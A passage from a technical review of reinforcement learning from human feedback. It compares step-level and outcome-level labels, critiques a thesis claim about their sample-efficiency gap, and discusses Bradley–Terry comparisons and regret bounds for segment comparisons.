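They also found a task in which learning from total rewards takes far more episodes than learning from step rewards. The task has only two steps, the agent knows how its actions change the state, and the reward depends on $d$ features in a simple way. An agent that sees the reward of each step needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, but one that sees only totals needs a number that grows exponentially with $d$. Good coverage makes the two kinds of feedback comparable, but simple rewards and short episodes are not enough to do so.

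### A claimed gap between answers and steps

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) compares ways to train a verifier, a program that reads a solution of $n$ steps and decides whether it reaches the right answer. Guo claims that a learner that sees only whether final answers are right needs about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as one that sees a label for every step. That is about 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

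The argument uses $n$ models that are right equally often but have their weak step in different places. Step labels show directly where a model is weak, whereas a learner with only answer labels has to search for the weak step. The two kinds of label are equally efficient unless models can reach the same answers through different intermediate steps, a property Guo calls *chain non-redundancy*.

Guo gives two reasons why the claim is compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues. First, their equivalence ignores polynomial factors in the length, so it allows a gap of $n/\ln n$, which is smaller than $n$. Second, the tasks differ, because a policy can be good even if the learned rewards credit the wrong steps, as long as the errors cancel over each attempt.

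However, the proof in the thesis doesn't establish the ratio. For $T$ examples, $n$ steps and a complexity measure $D$, it shows that the error is at most $D\,n\ln(T/n)/T$ with step labels and at least $D\,n\ln T/T$ with answer labels. With 10,000 examples and 20 steps, these bounds differ by a factor of 1.5, which approaches 1 as $T$ grows. In the appendix version, the lower bound for answer labels is below the upper bound for step labels, so the bounds don't establish a gap.

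The thesis also reports that, in measurements on competition problems averaging about 14 steps, step labels reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of 4.8, compared with the 5.4 predicted by the formula. This agrees with the advantage Lightman and colleagues found for step labels in their controlled comparison. A saving of that size is plausible, but how it grows with solution length remains unproved.

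### From thumbs to comparisons

The saturation argument is about absolute labels and is weaker for comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge who almost always gives a thumbs up to trajectories with totals of 20 and 18 will still prefer the better one 88% of the time.

The next table repeats the earlier calculation for comparisons, again with the difference of 2 spread evenly over the episode. The same formula is assumed to describe judgements of segments and of whole attempts. The learner needs enough data for the better policy's share of wins to exceed 50% by two standard errors.

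| Segments compared separately | Chance of preferring the better one | Pairs of attempts needed | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 62% | 17 | 67 |
| 20 | 52% | 80 | 1,600 |

Here dividing the episode slows learning, because each comparison is closer and the judge makes more mistakes. But if the whole difference comes from one stage, such as the placing, comparing the two placings is as likely to be right (88%) as comparing the whole attempts, and it also shows which stage was responsible. For attempts of similar quality, the reason to compare stages is therefore to locate the error, not to avoid saturation.

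Saturation is a problem again when two attempts differ greatly in total reward. When Jia and colleagues extended their theorem to comparisons of whole trajectories, the error bound gained a factor of $e^{2V_{\max}}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total. They describe this exponential growth as fundamental to the Bradley–Terry model. But *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents an algorithm that avoids it by learning from new comparisons, disproving a conjecture that no algorithm could. A learner with fixed recordings, as in Jia and colleagues' result, has to use the pairs it was given, whereas one that collects new comparisons can look for pairs whose outcome is uncertain.

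Most bounds for comparisons cover complete trajectories. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) bounds the regret of an agent that produces two or more trajectories in each round and learns which was better in every pair. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) treats comparisons of single actions and of whole trajectories, but nothing in between. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) compares each new trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. It also drops the assumption, which the segment bounds need, that a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards of its steps. The assumption fails when every sentence of a summary deserves a thumbs up but the whole summary does not, because the sentences repeat each other.

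There appears to be no regret bound for comparisons of segments or stages. The closest result for segment comparisons, by Assmus and colleagues, bounds the error in estimating a policy's value rather than the learning regret.

The earlier example of carrying or sliding a cup gives a simple lower bound on regret when the judge compares only behaviour from the same stage. These comparisons do not show whether a careful carry is worth 3 more or 3 less than a careful slide. A robot that always carries loses 3 per episode in one case and nothing in the other, and one that alternates loses an average of 1.5 per episode in both. Any strategy loses an average of at least 1.5 per episode in one of the two cases. Regret in that case therefore grows in proportion to $K$, however many same-stage labels the robot receives, until someone compares a carry with a slide.
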